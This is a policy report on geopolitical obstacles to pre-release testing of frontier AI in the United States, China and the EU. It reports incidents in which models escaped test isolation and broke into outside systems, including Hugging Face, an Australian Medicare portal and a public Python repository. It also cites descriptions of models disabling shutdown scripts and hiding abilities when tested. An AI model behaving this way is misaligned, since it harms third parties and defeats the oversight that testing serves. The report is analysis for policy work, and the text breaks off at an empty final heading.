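# Geopolitical obstacles to testing frontier AI before release: the United States, China and the European Union

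## What testing before release involves and what states would have to agree

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability any developer has reached. These models write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Some of these abilities would also help someone break into a computer network or make a biological weapon. Pre-deployment testing, or pre-deployment evaluation, measures a model's dangerous abilities and the strength of its safeguards before the developer releases it.

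Developers have tested their own models before release for several years. Governments now want a role in this testing, and the United States, China and the European Union each approach it differently. They have not agreed on who should test a model, which dangers to test for, or who may see the results. By early December 2026, an exchange of testing practices was on the agenda for talks between Washington and Beijing, but the two governments had not agreed to test any model together. What they could agree on depends a good deal on what a test involves.

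### The steps of a test

A tester first needs access to some version of the model to run. The tester may work for the developer, a private evaluation company or a government body such as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

The next step is elicitation, in which testers use prompting, tools and extra training to bring out a model's full ability. Weak elicitation makes a model look safer than it is, because a model that fails at a task in a chat window may succeed once it has a code editor, many attempts and a lot of computing power. *Why we should regulate AI before development*, an essay from the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, cites findings by Google DeepMind and OpenAI that added tools and structure can give a model dangerous abilities it did not show without them.

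The test set-up also changes how a model behaves. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI's account of a break-in by its own models, reports that a model's tendency to compromise the systems around it during a hacking test could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the standard ChatGPT instructions and software. Two testers using different set-ups could therefore publish very different but accurate figures for the same model.

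The tester next gives the model a set of tasks. Cyber abilities are usually tested with capture-the-flag exercises, which Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes. The model gets a fictional scenario and is told that a piece of secret information, the "flag", is on another machine on the network. It has to break in and retrieve the flag by any method it can find. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, began with 40 such challenges in February 2025 and has since added benchmarks that require a model to find previously unknown flaws in software. Some tasks are very hard. ExploitGym, a benchmark that OpenAI uses, has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had answered correctly before July 2026.

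Testers measure a model's biological abilities indirectly, because they cannot let it help make a pathogen to see whether it would succeed. They ask it questions about laboratory work and compare its answers with those of specialists. The questions can be secret. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, point out that evaluations for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear abilities involve national security information, which could leak to participants.

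Testing for loss of control, in which a model acts outside the direction of the people running it, requires a different kind of task. Testers want to know what the model can do, such as copying itself to other machines, and what it tends to do without being asked. In September 2026 Anthropic published results from a hacking exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted scope. Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30%. Anthropic was cautious about applying such figures to real conditions, because the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated.

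To interpret a score, the tester has to compare it with a threshold, a level of ability fixed in advance at which extra precautions become due. A compute threshold, by contrast, imposes extra duties on any model trained with more than a set amount of computation, counted in floating-point operations, regardless of the model's abilities. Developers write ability thresholds into their own safety policies, and the wording can lead to disputes. In February 2026 a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had violated California's AI safety law with GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI disputed this, saying that a statement in the model's safety report was meant to clarify ambiguous language in its Preparedness Framework, the company's rulebook for dangerous abilities (Fortune, 2026). Two governments could disagree in the same way over the wording of a shared threshold.

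In the last step, the developer decides whether to release the model as it stands, add safeguards, limit who may use it or hold it back. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic said the Mythos model it announced in April 2026 was so capable at hacking that the company could release it only to a small group of trusted organisations.

### Levels of access

The shallowest level is the ordinary interface that paying customers use. Refusals and filters are active, so the tester learns how well the product resists misuse, but much less about what the model could do for someone who got around those defences. Getting around them can be cheap. CFG cites research in which a small amount of extra training, costing perhaps 200 dollars, removed a model's safety mechanisms.

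A safeguards-reduced model has some or all of its refusals and filters removed. US developers frequently supply CAISI with such versions, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a statement from NIST, the standards institute that houses the centre. Developers remove more safeguards for some tests than for others. In the Claude tests that Anthropic reviewed in July 2026, the models ran without the classifiers and monitoring that normally guard against misuse, but they kept their safety training. For some other tests, the company uses "helpful-only" versions, which lack that training too. A foreign government reading a test result would need to know which kind of version the tester had used.

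The deepest level is access to the weights, the trained parameters that make up the model. A tester who has them can train the model further, run it on isolated or classified computers and examine its internal workings. Anthropic examined the internal workings of its own models to check whether what a model wrote about its situation matched its internal state, and found weak evidence that in some cases it did not. Anyone who has a copy of the weights can also use the model, pass it on or lose it to a thief, so a developer has every reason to refuse them to a rival state's testers. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so a foreign agency can test it as deeply as it likes without asking, but only after the release, which nobody can undo.

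### Why the question crosses borders

Developers sell frontier models worldwide, so a model reaches people in many countries even if only one government, or none, has tested it. Model weights spread even more easily. CFG cites the unintended release of Meta's LLaMA as a case of a model spreading without its developer's consent. Open-weight models are also too capable for governments to ignore. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) wrote in July that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, showed that open-weight models could match the best closed ones.

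A strict test in one country only partly protects people there if developers elsewhere can release comparable models untested. Rival states cannot manage a cross-border risk alone, which Bucknall and colleagues list among the ordinary reasons why rivals cooperate on strategic technology.

### A ladder of possible agreements

Bucknall and colleagues divide cooperation into coordination, in which parties pursue common goals separately, and collaboration, in which they do the work together. The ministerial statement from the 2024 Seoul summit, which 27 nations and the EU signed, is their example of the former; a joint testing exercise by the US and British AI safety institutes is their example of the latter. Agreements on testing need a finer scale. From weakest to strongest, states could agree on:

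1. Exchange of methods. Governments tell one another how they isolate a model, how hard they push it and how they score the results. No model and no result changes hands.
2. Common thresholds. Governments settle which level of ability counts as dangerous, and each measures models against it with its own testers.
3. Mutual recognition. One authority accepts another's test results in place of its own. It has to trust the other's skill and honesty, and to know that the model on sale is the same as the model in the test.
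4. Joint tests. Testers from two or more governments run the same test on the same model and see the same results.
5. Access for foreign testers. A state lets another state's testers examine models built on its territory, at a deeper level than the ordinary interface. The UK AI Security Institute already tests American models with their cyber filters off, but it is the agency of an ally.
6. Release that depends on passing. Governments bind themselves to keep a model off the market until it has passed an agreed test. Each then needs verification, a means of checking that the other side keeps its promise.

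The following sections use this ladder to classify what governments have done and what others have proposed. The order is rough. For example, mutual recognition may take more trust than a joint test, because in a joint test each side sees the results for itself.

The least demanding form of cooperation has a precedent between enemies. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon. Bucknall and colleagues explain that both sides plainly gained from preventing accidents, and that the early devices were simple enough to describe without revealing weapons secrets. They judge shared protocols and research on verification to be promising areas for cooperation between rivals today. It is less clear whether methods for testing hacking ability can be shared as safely, since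 a good set of hacking tasks is also useful for training a model to hack.

### Harm before release: the incidents of 2026

The top rung is based on the assumption that a model becomes dangerous to outsiders only when it is released. That assumption came into doubt between July and October 2026, when US developers reported that models had entered other organisations' systems during testing or training, in one case as early as January.

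The first disclosure came on 21 July, when OpenAI (2026) reported that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during an internal test of hacking ability. OpenAI had reduced the models' refusals and left off its usual filters to measure the most they could do. The test environment had no direct internet connection, but the models escaped through an unknown flaw in supporting software and searched Hugging Face's systems for the test answers. OpenAI's fuller account in August attributed the break-in mainly to a research model that the company had never meant to release, so a rule requiring a test before release would not have applied to that model. The company also found that its monitoring system, which was not running on these tests, would have alerted staff more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face.

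Anthropic then searched about 141,000 of its own test runs and found that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations. In August, while gathering records for METR, an independent evaluation organisation, it found test runs that the search had missed, including the January case. A later scan of roughly 481 million records found no others as severe. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misconfigured environment had left the connection open. In the case that worries Anthropic most, Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the public repository from which most Python software comes, and 15 real systems installed it within about an hour. In July the company called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. By September it had concluded instead that the models had disregarded evidence that their targets were real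 and had acted recklessly. Its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment this severe.

Meta confirmed a similar intrusion on 5 August (Reuters, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, 2026), and in September Google confirmed that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a test in May. According to the reports that Willison collected, one outside testing company, Irregular, was involved in incidents at all four developers. Governments that relied on a single shared tester would likewise be exposed to its mistakes.

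The UK AI Security Institute, a government tester, also had trouble. In late July it recorded 19 cases, across 122 attempts at two exercises, in which models acted on the live internet without permission. OpenAI reported that two of the cases involved one of its models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) adds that the institute had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access. The institute knew of no resulting harm, but a state that admits foreign testers would still have to settle how they contain a model and who is responsible for any damage if it escapes.

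Some of the systems entered belonged to other countries' governments. In October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the company's models had accessed government websites there "during internal training and evaluation", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026). Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that the models accessed at least five federal and state sites, and that OpenAI has notified over 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents. One of the Australian sites was a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026) reports that an agent got into the portal in June and that OpenAI, which says it discovered the breach in August, notified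 the government on 10 September by emailing a general mailbox. Investigators had found no sign that the agent reached personal information. A test at the point of release would not have prevented this breach. Preventing it would have required rules on how developers isolate and monitor models during training and testing, and a separate rule would have had to require the developer to warn Australia promptly when isolation failed.

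## How the United States tests models

No federal law requires American developers to submit frontier models for testing. Developers give federal testers access under voluntary agreements. In June 2026, an executive order added a second channel, in which the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, decides which models need special treatment. This channel is also formally voluntary, but the government showed that same month that it could stop a model by other means.

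### CAISI and its agreements with developers

In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, part of NIST, signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for Congress, says the agreements gave NIST "access to major new models" from each company before and after public release. It also notes that they did not provide for public transparency about the tests or include every frontier developer.

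In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping the word "safety". The new name fits a wider shift that the Congressional Research Service sees in federal policy, from making AI systems follow human values to protecting them against outside threats such as cyberattacks.

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The earlier partnerships had by then been renegotiated to align with the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. Under the agreements CAISI examines models before release, assesses them again afterwards and does research with the companies. Developers often supply versions with reduced safeguards for this work. Staff from other agencies may join an evaluation, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts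 on AI and national security. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments, which matters for any test that draws on secret knowledge of weapons.

NIST reported that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of unreleased state-of-the-art models. The announcement does not identify the models or give any results. Foreign officials cannot learn from it how hard CAISI's testers pushed the models or whether any developer changed a model because of the findings.

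NIST says the agreements are also meant to give the government a clear understanding of "the state of international AI competition", a purpose other governments are likely to notice. CAISI, which has evaluated Chinese models too, both looks for dangers in models and helps Washington judge who is ahead. A government that let CAISI test one of its country's unreleased models would give the United States a measurement of its industry's progress.

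### The executive order of June 2026

The government went further after Anthropic announced in April that its Mythos model was too capable at hacking for general release. The Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, traces the June executive order to that announcement. The law firm Crowell & Moring reports in *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026) that President Trump had planned to sign a first version on 21 May but pulled back over concerns that it would "get in the way of" American competitiveness. That draft gave the government 90 days to review a model. The version Trump signed on 2 June allows 30, according to the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

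Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave agencies 60 days to build a classified benchmark for the advanced cyber abilities of AI models. They also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides whether a model qualifies, after consulting the national cyber director and other officials. The government shares its assessments with developers "as appropriate".

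Within the same 60 days, the agencies had to design a voluntary framework for developers. Under it, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development counts as covered. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the model is released to "trusted partners", under rules that protect the model's confidentiality and the company's intellectual property. The developer and the government choose these partners together, and the partners get the model early to strengthen the cyber defences of critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems. The public may wait longer than 30 days.

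The order's threshold concerns only hacking. A model would not qualify as a covered frontier model for being able to help someone make a biological weapon or for tending to act outside its operators' control, although CAISI can agree with developers to test for such dangers. The head of an intelligence agency, the NSA, decides which models to designate, and the agencies in charge need only consult NIST, CAISI's parent body. Foreign regulators may find the NSA more awkward to deal with than a standards institute.

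The Congressional Research Service lists several ways the scheme could fall short. Major developers may decline to take part, the criteria may be too narrow, or the review may be too short to find the risks. Federal systems would hold sensitive details about models, which would make them a target for attackers. Companies that join may face probing questions about a model's architecture and training data. The order also relies on existing budgets, and the service found it unclear what resources the technical work would have.

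Trump explains why the scheme is voluntary in the order's opening section, where he credits American leadership in AI partly to the fact that "we refuse to stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". The section on frontier models ends with a clause saying that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. The clause limits what officials can do under that section, but does not affect any powers they hold under other laws.

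### Export controls and the release of GPT-5.6

The Commerce Department used one of those other powers ten days later. On 12 June its Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with a directive on two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, according to Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026), a court filing by a nonprofit that is suing for documents about the government's role. The directive required Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to the models, according to Brookings' *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models*, and led to both models being suspended worldwide. The bureau had not previously used export controls to restrict access to a model. Access to Mythos 5 returned first for trusted partners, whom the government did not name, and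 the bureau lifted the controls entirely on 30 June.

Brookings argues that the episode damaged the administration's plan to spread American AI abroad, because it increased other governments' desire for systems that Washington cannot switch off. A foreign agency that depends on access to an American model for testing can also lose that access in an afternoon.

OpenAI received a request instead of a directive. The company had planned to launch its GPT-5.6 models to everyone, but on 26 June it introduced them to a small group of trusted partners whose participation it had disclosed to the government. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), an analysis by a risk consultancy, quotes OpenAI as saying it does not believe "this kind of government access process should become the long-term default". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

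By mid-July the administration was also deciding which companies and agencies could use the newest models early, according to a CNBC story republished by ChinaTechNews, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made that choice themselves, through their own cyber defence programmes. A White House official told CNBC that the White House does not provide approvals for private companies' releases.

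### The unpublished framework

A White House official confirmed to reporters that officials had finished the framework by the 1 August deadline, but gave no details of its contents (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The White House also would not disclose who had seen the document or when companies would start to use it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). It previewed the framework to a selected group of technology companies on 4 August. Smaller and open-source developers were largely missing from those conversations, according to Stan (2026) in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*.

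Outsiders know about the text mainly from people briefed on the White House meetings, who described it to Axios. Protect Democracy summarises their account. The framework covers closed-source systems whose abilities are advanced enough to threaten national security, but apparently does not define those terms clearly. That scope is broader than the order's, which refers only to cyber abilities. During the 30-day review, the model stays in a high-security environment that logs access, and even the developer's employees face restrictions on using it. Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review.

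The framework does not cover open-source models or restrict them after release. An open-weight model as capable as Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 would therefore be exempt from the review even if an American company had built it.

Groups from both left and right have pressed the White House to publish the text. In September, more than 25 of them signed a letter, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, which argued that secrecy entrenches the biggest developers and leaves everyone else uninformed. Protect Democracy had asked four agencies in August for the text, the names of the participating companies and the legal basis, and it sued on 1 September. Its *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) agrees that frontier models need rigorous testing, but objects that the executive branch is choosing which products reach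 the market with no oversight from Congress or outside experts.

The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, when CBS News ran *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Later that month the administration reached an agreement with Protect Democracy in the lawsuit, but it then declined to produce key documents in a letter from the Office of the National Cyber Director. *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, published by The Information around the start of November, described the letter. No release appears to have followed by early December.

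The administration has explained little of its reasoning in public. The order classifies only the benchmark, and an unnamed White House official told Axios that being unclassified did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Hiding the benchmark itself is defensible, because a developer that knew the tasks could train a model to do well or badly on them, and an attacker could learn which abilities the NSA fears most. Those reasons do not clearly apply to the terms of participation or to how the government picks trusted partners, particularly since it has already shown the framework to competing companies.

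The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes a compromise in which federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, would assess models independently and federal agencies would make the final decision. Mingyan Liu, who wrote the paper, objects that the NSA director now both sets the standard and rules on whether a model meets it, which leaves no outsider in a position to catch errors. The research centres already have secure facilities and take no money from developers. NIST would also publish criteria for trusted partners, so companies and foreign governments would learn who qualifies for early access and why, though the benchmark could remain secret.

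### Voluntary review or licensing

The Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, calls the result a licensing system in practice. Adam Conner, who wrote its analysis, concedes that no single step creates one, but the government now sets the standard that a model must meet, influences who gets it early and signals when the public may have it. Conner reads the June export controls as an implicit threat to every developer, and is certain that OpenAI had them in mind when it agreed two weeks later to limit GPT-5.6. The fear is that a president could secretly show favouritism, by holding back one company's model and allowing a rival's, or by letting one political party's committee use a new model before an election.

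Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and asks Congress to give the government a temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override.

The administration can cite the clause against licensing and its official's denial that it approves releases. According to an analysis on the legal site Just Security, the administration could not lawfully have created a permit requirement without a statute, and courts would quickly block an attempt. But export controls give the government an existing authority to invoke, although nobody had extended them to cover access to a model before June.

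On the public evidence, the critics better describe how the system worked in the summer of 2026. A developer that ignored the framework would break no published rule, but it would know that the government had taken a competitor's models offline worldwide at 90 minutes' notice. The critics' account of OpenAI's motives is weaker. The company acknowledged a request and presented its compliance as the best way to reach wider release, and nothing public shows that officials threatened it. For a foreign government judging the value of an American review, the lack of published rules matters more than what the system is called, because it cannot compare the review's conditions with its own as it could with an ordinary licensing system.

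The American rules that are public and binding come from the states. The law firm Pillsbury notes that New York and California have passed laws regulating frontier models, while a bipartisan draft bill in Congress would temporarily override certain state AI laws.

### What the design means for agreements abroad

It is hard for countries to agree on common thresholds while the American threshold for hacking is classified. Washington could share it with close allies under existing secrecy arrangements, but could hardly share it with Beijing, and European regulators could not cite it in a public decision. Secrecy also hinders mutual recognition. A foreign authority that accepted an American result would not know what the model had passed, and might not know whether the NSA had designated it at all.

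Because participation is voluntary, American negotiators also have little to promise. They could offer to describe CAISI's methods, since that commits no company to anything, but they could not guarantee that every American developer will submit its next model. A treaty that made release depend on passing a test would require the kind of permit that the order disclaims. Congress would probably have to act first.

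It is even less clear whether developers may show unreleased models to other governments. The executive order does not mention foreign testers. According to Protect Democracy's filing, the White House has refused to say whether any foreign government is among the trusted partners. If Axios's sources are right about the restrictions during the 30-day review, a foreign agency could hardly test a covered model at the same time as the American agency.

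In late September, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the UK AI Security Institute new models until the United States had reviewed them. The institute has built its work around access to the most advanced models before release, and has found dozens of vulnerabilities that way. But it has no legal power to compel companies to share models and relies on their goodwill, as *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) explains. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes the justification for the request as "Because they're American companies". Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) gives a more practical reason, that the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before developers shared them with partners. That reason supports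 letting the United States test first, but does not by itself require keeping an ally out until release.

The companies did not object, according to a Politico report cited in *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026), an article on the dispute in the Russian newspaper Kommersant. Anthropic limited the institute's access to Claude Mythos 5.1. Kelly (2026) noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that this was the second time in a month the company had declined to submit a model to the British testers. Trump had said that "globalist" organisations should not interfere in the development of American models.

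The White House then reversed its position. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that American developers could again give Britain early access without coming into conflict with the administration. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) described the change as a softer stance on international safety work. Britain had lost and regained its assured access within about three weeks, without any change to published rules. The reversal restores the closest cooperation any foreign tester has with American developers, but a later request could end it just as quickly.

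The permission reported in October concerned Britain and did not settle whether developers may share models with other foreign governments. Two days after the Telegraph's report, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an article for the legal publication Lawfare, still listed whether the framework precludes such sharing among the unknowns. The European Union's AI Office is in a less certain position than the British institute, because no equivalent permission for it appears to be public. An American developer that wanted to show the AI Office a model before release would have to ask the White House whether it could, or go ahead and risk a reaction like the one in September.

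## How China tests models

Unlike American federal law, Chinese law requires developers to assess a generative AI service before they offer it to the public. But this assessment mainly covers prohibited content. Testing for dangerous abilities, such as help with hacking or biological weapons, is voluntary, although a few Chinese institutions and companies now do it.

### Assessment and filing

China's 2023 Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services require some providers to carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, which keeps registries of algorithms and models (Carvao, 2026, *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington*). The requirement applies to services with "public opinion properties" or "capacity for social mobilization", terms broad enough to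 cover almost any public chatbot. Developers do not have to file models they use only in-house.

The detailed tests are in a national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025. TC260, the national technical committee for cybersecurity standards, administers it. According to Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, a commentary on an earlier draft, the Interim Measures govern services directly and the technical requirements support them with more specific rules. The standard is recommended rather than mandatory, as its GB/T prefix indicates, but it was written to support filing, so a provider that wants to file has good reason to meet it.

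Providers carry out the assessment themselves, and regulators and outside evaluators can use the same standard to check their work. The organisations that drafted the standard include DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu and MiniMax, as well as a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

A service that misses any required result in a part of the assessment fails that part. In practice, the provider then has to correct the model and retest it before it can expect to complete the filing. Under the Interim Measures, regulators can also order corrections and, in serious cases, suspend a service. It is less clear how officials reach their decisions. According to CoinCentral's *DeepSeek Calls for Greater Transparency in China's Growing AI Oversight* (2025), researchers from DeepSeek and Alibaba described the filing system as fast-growing but opaque to the developers who go through it.

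### What the standard measures

The standard lists 31 risks. Eight concern "socialist core values" and include incitement to subvert state power, harm to the national image, separatism, terrorism and obscenity. Nine are forms of discrimination. Twelve cover commercial violations, such as infringing intellectual property, and harm to other people's rights, such as their privacy. The last two are inaccurate and unhelpful answers in sensitive services such as medicine and finance.

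The provider builds its own banks of test questions and draws samples from them. These are the minimum quantities and the pass marks:

| Object of the test | Size of question bank | Sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content the model generates | 2,000 | 1,000 questions by hand and 1,000 by software | At least 90% of answers free of all 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
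| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 questions | Refuses at most 5% |
| Training data | None | 4,000 items by hand and 10% of the data by software, for each type of data | At least 96% clean by hand and 98% by software |

A model can pass the content test with up to 100 bad answers in 1,000. The standard applies to the model's unfiltered output, which makes the test more demanding than one of the finished product.

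One refusal test uses questions the model should refuse, and the other uses questions it should answer. If a cautious developer trained its model to refuse anything political, the model would do well on the first test but fail the second, because the second test's question bank must include questions about China's political system, beliefs, history and "heroic martyrs". Providers must update all the banks at least monthly and repeat the assessment after important changes to the model.

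The standard's list of 31 risks does not explicitly include help with hacking or biological weapons. A question about making a bomb could fall under terrorism or danger to people's health, but the tester would learn only whether the model gave a bad answer. The standard's methods do not include elicitation, which tries to bring out a model's full ability. The standard does cover some conventional security. It requires providers to inspect models for backdoors, audit the software they build on and keep the training environment separate from the one that serves users.

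The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, the American research centre that translated the standard, questions how far regulators can enforce the standard's stricter provisions while Chinese companies compete fiercely and replace their models quickly.

### TC260's framework and the rules in preparation

TC260 also publishes an AI Safety Governance Framework, which covers a much wider set of dangers, and has released a new version every year since 2024. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) found that version 2.0 showed growing concern about the abuse of open-source models and loss of control over AI, alongside the Communist Party's constant attention to information content. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* reports that version 2.0 also recommended precautions for developers,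 such as a way to roll a model back to an earlier version.

*AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, which TC260 wrote under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration, came out on 14 September 2026. It gives AI agents their own category of risk and warns that AI lets people with little technical skill carry out complex cyberattacks. It also describes models that disabled their own shutdown scripts, hid their abilities when they detected a test, or broke out of isolation and entered real outside systems to improve their scores. The last of these closely matches what American developers had disclosed over the summer. TC260 concludes that such behaviour casts doubt on whether safety tests still work. Testers in Washington and London share this worry.

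In 陈's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), an interview from the state broadcaster, Wen Yuheng, a specialist in AI law at China University of Political Science and Law, says the framework is voluntary guidance that regulators can still use as a yardstick when they supervise companies. Chinese developers may feel more pressure from it than its legal status suggests, but it does not require them to run a particular test or withhold a model.

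Some of the framework's content would be useful in an international agreement. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), an article from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), reports that TC260 has a separate tier for advanced systems trained with around 10²⁶ FLOP. The article, which predates version 3.0, puts South Korea's reference point at about the same level.

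More binding rules may follow. In July, Chen's *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (2026) reported that the authorities had begun to build a benchmark for large models that would cover, among other risks, data leaks and hallucinations (confident false statements). In November officials described plans for safety standards covering AI systems from development to deployment, and for legislation on data, computing power and key applications. AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), a summary of the news coverage, links the plans to the fear that AI could escape human control, but gives no timetable. As of early December, China does not appear to have any rule in force that requires developers to test for catastrophic risks before release.

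### The Shanghai framework and its results

The most developed Chinese method for such tests comes from Shanghai AI Laboratory, a nonprofit research institute, and Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety. They published their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in July 2025. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) describes how it works. Each risk has a yellow line, which serves as an early warning, and a red line, which marks an unacceptable outcome. A model that approaches a yellow line needs stronger protection and more oversight before work on it continues. Crossing a red line can lead to limits on further development or public release.

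One red line for biology is "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents". Testers look for signs of this with WMDP-Bio and LAB-Bench, two sets of questions on hazardous biology and laboratory research. Because the questions are public, a foreign agency could run them on the same model and compare scores, which it cannot do with the NSA's classified benchmark. However, developers can also train their models on public questions.

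The laboratory published its first results that same month in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), which covers seven risk areas. No model crossed a red line. None crossed even the lower yellow line for cyber offence or for uncontrolled AI research and development, but most crossed it for persuasion and manipulation. These findings describe the models of mid-2025, and hacking ability in particular has grown a great deal since. An updated report published in February, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), added 17 harder scenarios to the laboratory's hacking benchmark and tested a method in which one AI system attacks software while another repairs the flaws.

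A second version of the framework sets red lines for cyber offence, biological and chemical threats, large-scale manipulation and loss of control. The laboratory and Concordia AI publish the framework as an example for developers to adopt, and neither can stop a company from releasing a model. GCSP's article therefore overstates the framework's force when it states that they require testing for extreme risks before release. Chinese companies have also signed voluntary commitments to assess how people might abuse AI in "frontier fields", but the wording lets each signatory decide which tests to run.

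China has also set up the China AI Safety and Development Association, which began work in February 2025 and, according to Longterm Wiki, describes itself as the equivalent of the AI safety institutes in Britain, the United States and elsewhere. Foreign institutes can talk to it about testing, but it is less clear that it could run a joint test, since it is not a regulator and the published Chinese results on dangerous abilities come mostly from Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI. A British or American official looking for a technical partner might do better to approach those two directly. Both are part of an active field. 新浪科技's *多份AI安全治理成果在上海集中发布* (2026) describes a Shanghai forum in July where more than 20 experts and policymakers discussed monitoring frontier risks and emergency plans for agents that escape control.

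### Why open weights raise the stakes

Chinese developers often release their models as open weights. When someone finds a problem in a model that runs only on the developer's servers, the developer can add a filter, ban an abusive user or withdraw the model. It cannot do this with copies that people have already downloaded, so testing before release is its last chance to find a problem and withhold the model.

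Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) wrote *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* as a joint project of Concordia AI and Z.AI, the company behind the GLM models. They argue that testers should measure the most that a well-equipped attacker could get out of an open-weight model, because its behaviour on the day of release is a poor guide to what it can do after people modify it. They recommend that testers carry out the attack themselves, by training the model on harmful material or editing its weights, and then measure its abilities in areas such as biology and hacking.

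Safeguards inside the model are easy to remove. Tse and colleagues cite research that recovered dangerous knowledge after leading methods had made a model forget it, by training the model on as few as ten unrelated examples. Filtering hazardous material out of the training data lasts longer, since nobody can reactivate knowledge that the model never acquired. A user can still supply the missing information, for example through a search tool.

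For these reasons, Tse and colleagues would treat an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a hosted one. A model in their green zone may be released in full, one in the yellow zone needs a restricted or gradual release, and the developer suspends release of a model in the red zone. Z.AI released GLM-5.3 gradually. It first gave the model to vetted security partners in controlled settings, then opened wider access through its own interface, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations.

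Openness also has safety benefits. Independent researchers can examine a model, and defenders can adapt it to find flaws in their own networks. The largest models need so much computing power that few attackers could retrain one. If a comparable model is already freely available, a further release may add little danger. Tse and colleagues accept this last argument but point out that small increases in danger can add up. They leave loss of control out of their framework because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. That choice is debatable, because the owner of a hosted model can switch it off, while nobody can recall every copy of an open one.

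The compulsory assessment does not fit open-weight releases well. The national standard defines a provider as someone who offers a service through an interactive or programmable interface, and posting weights for download is not obviously such a service. CoinCentral warns that exemptions for open-source AI could create risks if nobody monitors them. A company abroad can run downloaded Chinese weights for its own customers without filing anything in China.

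### What developers test and publish

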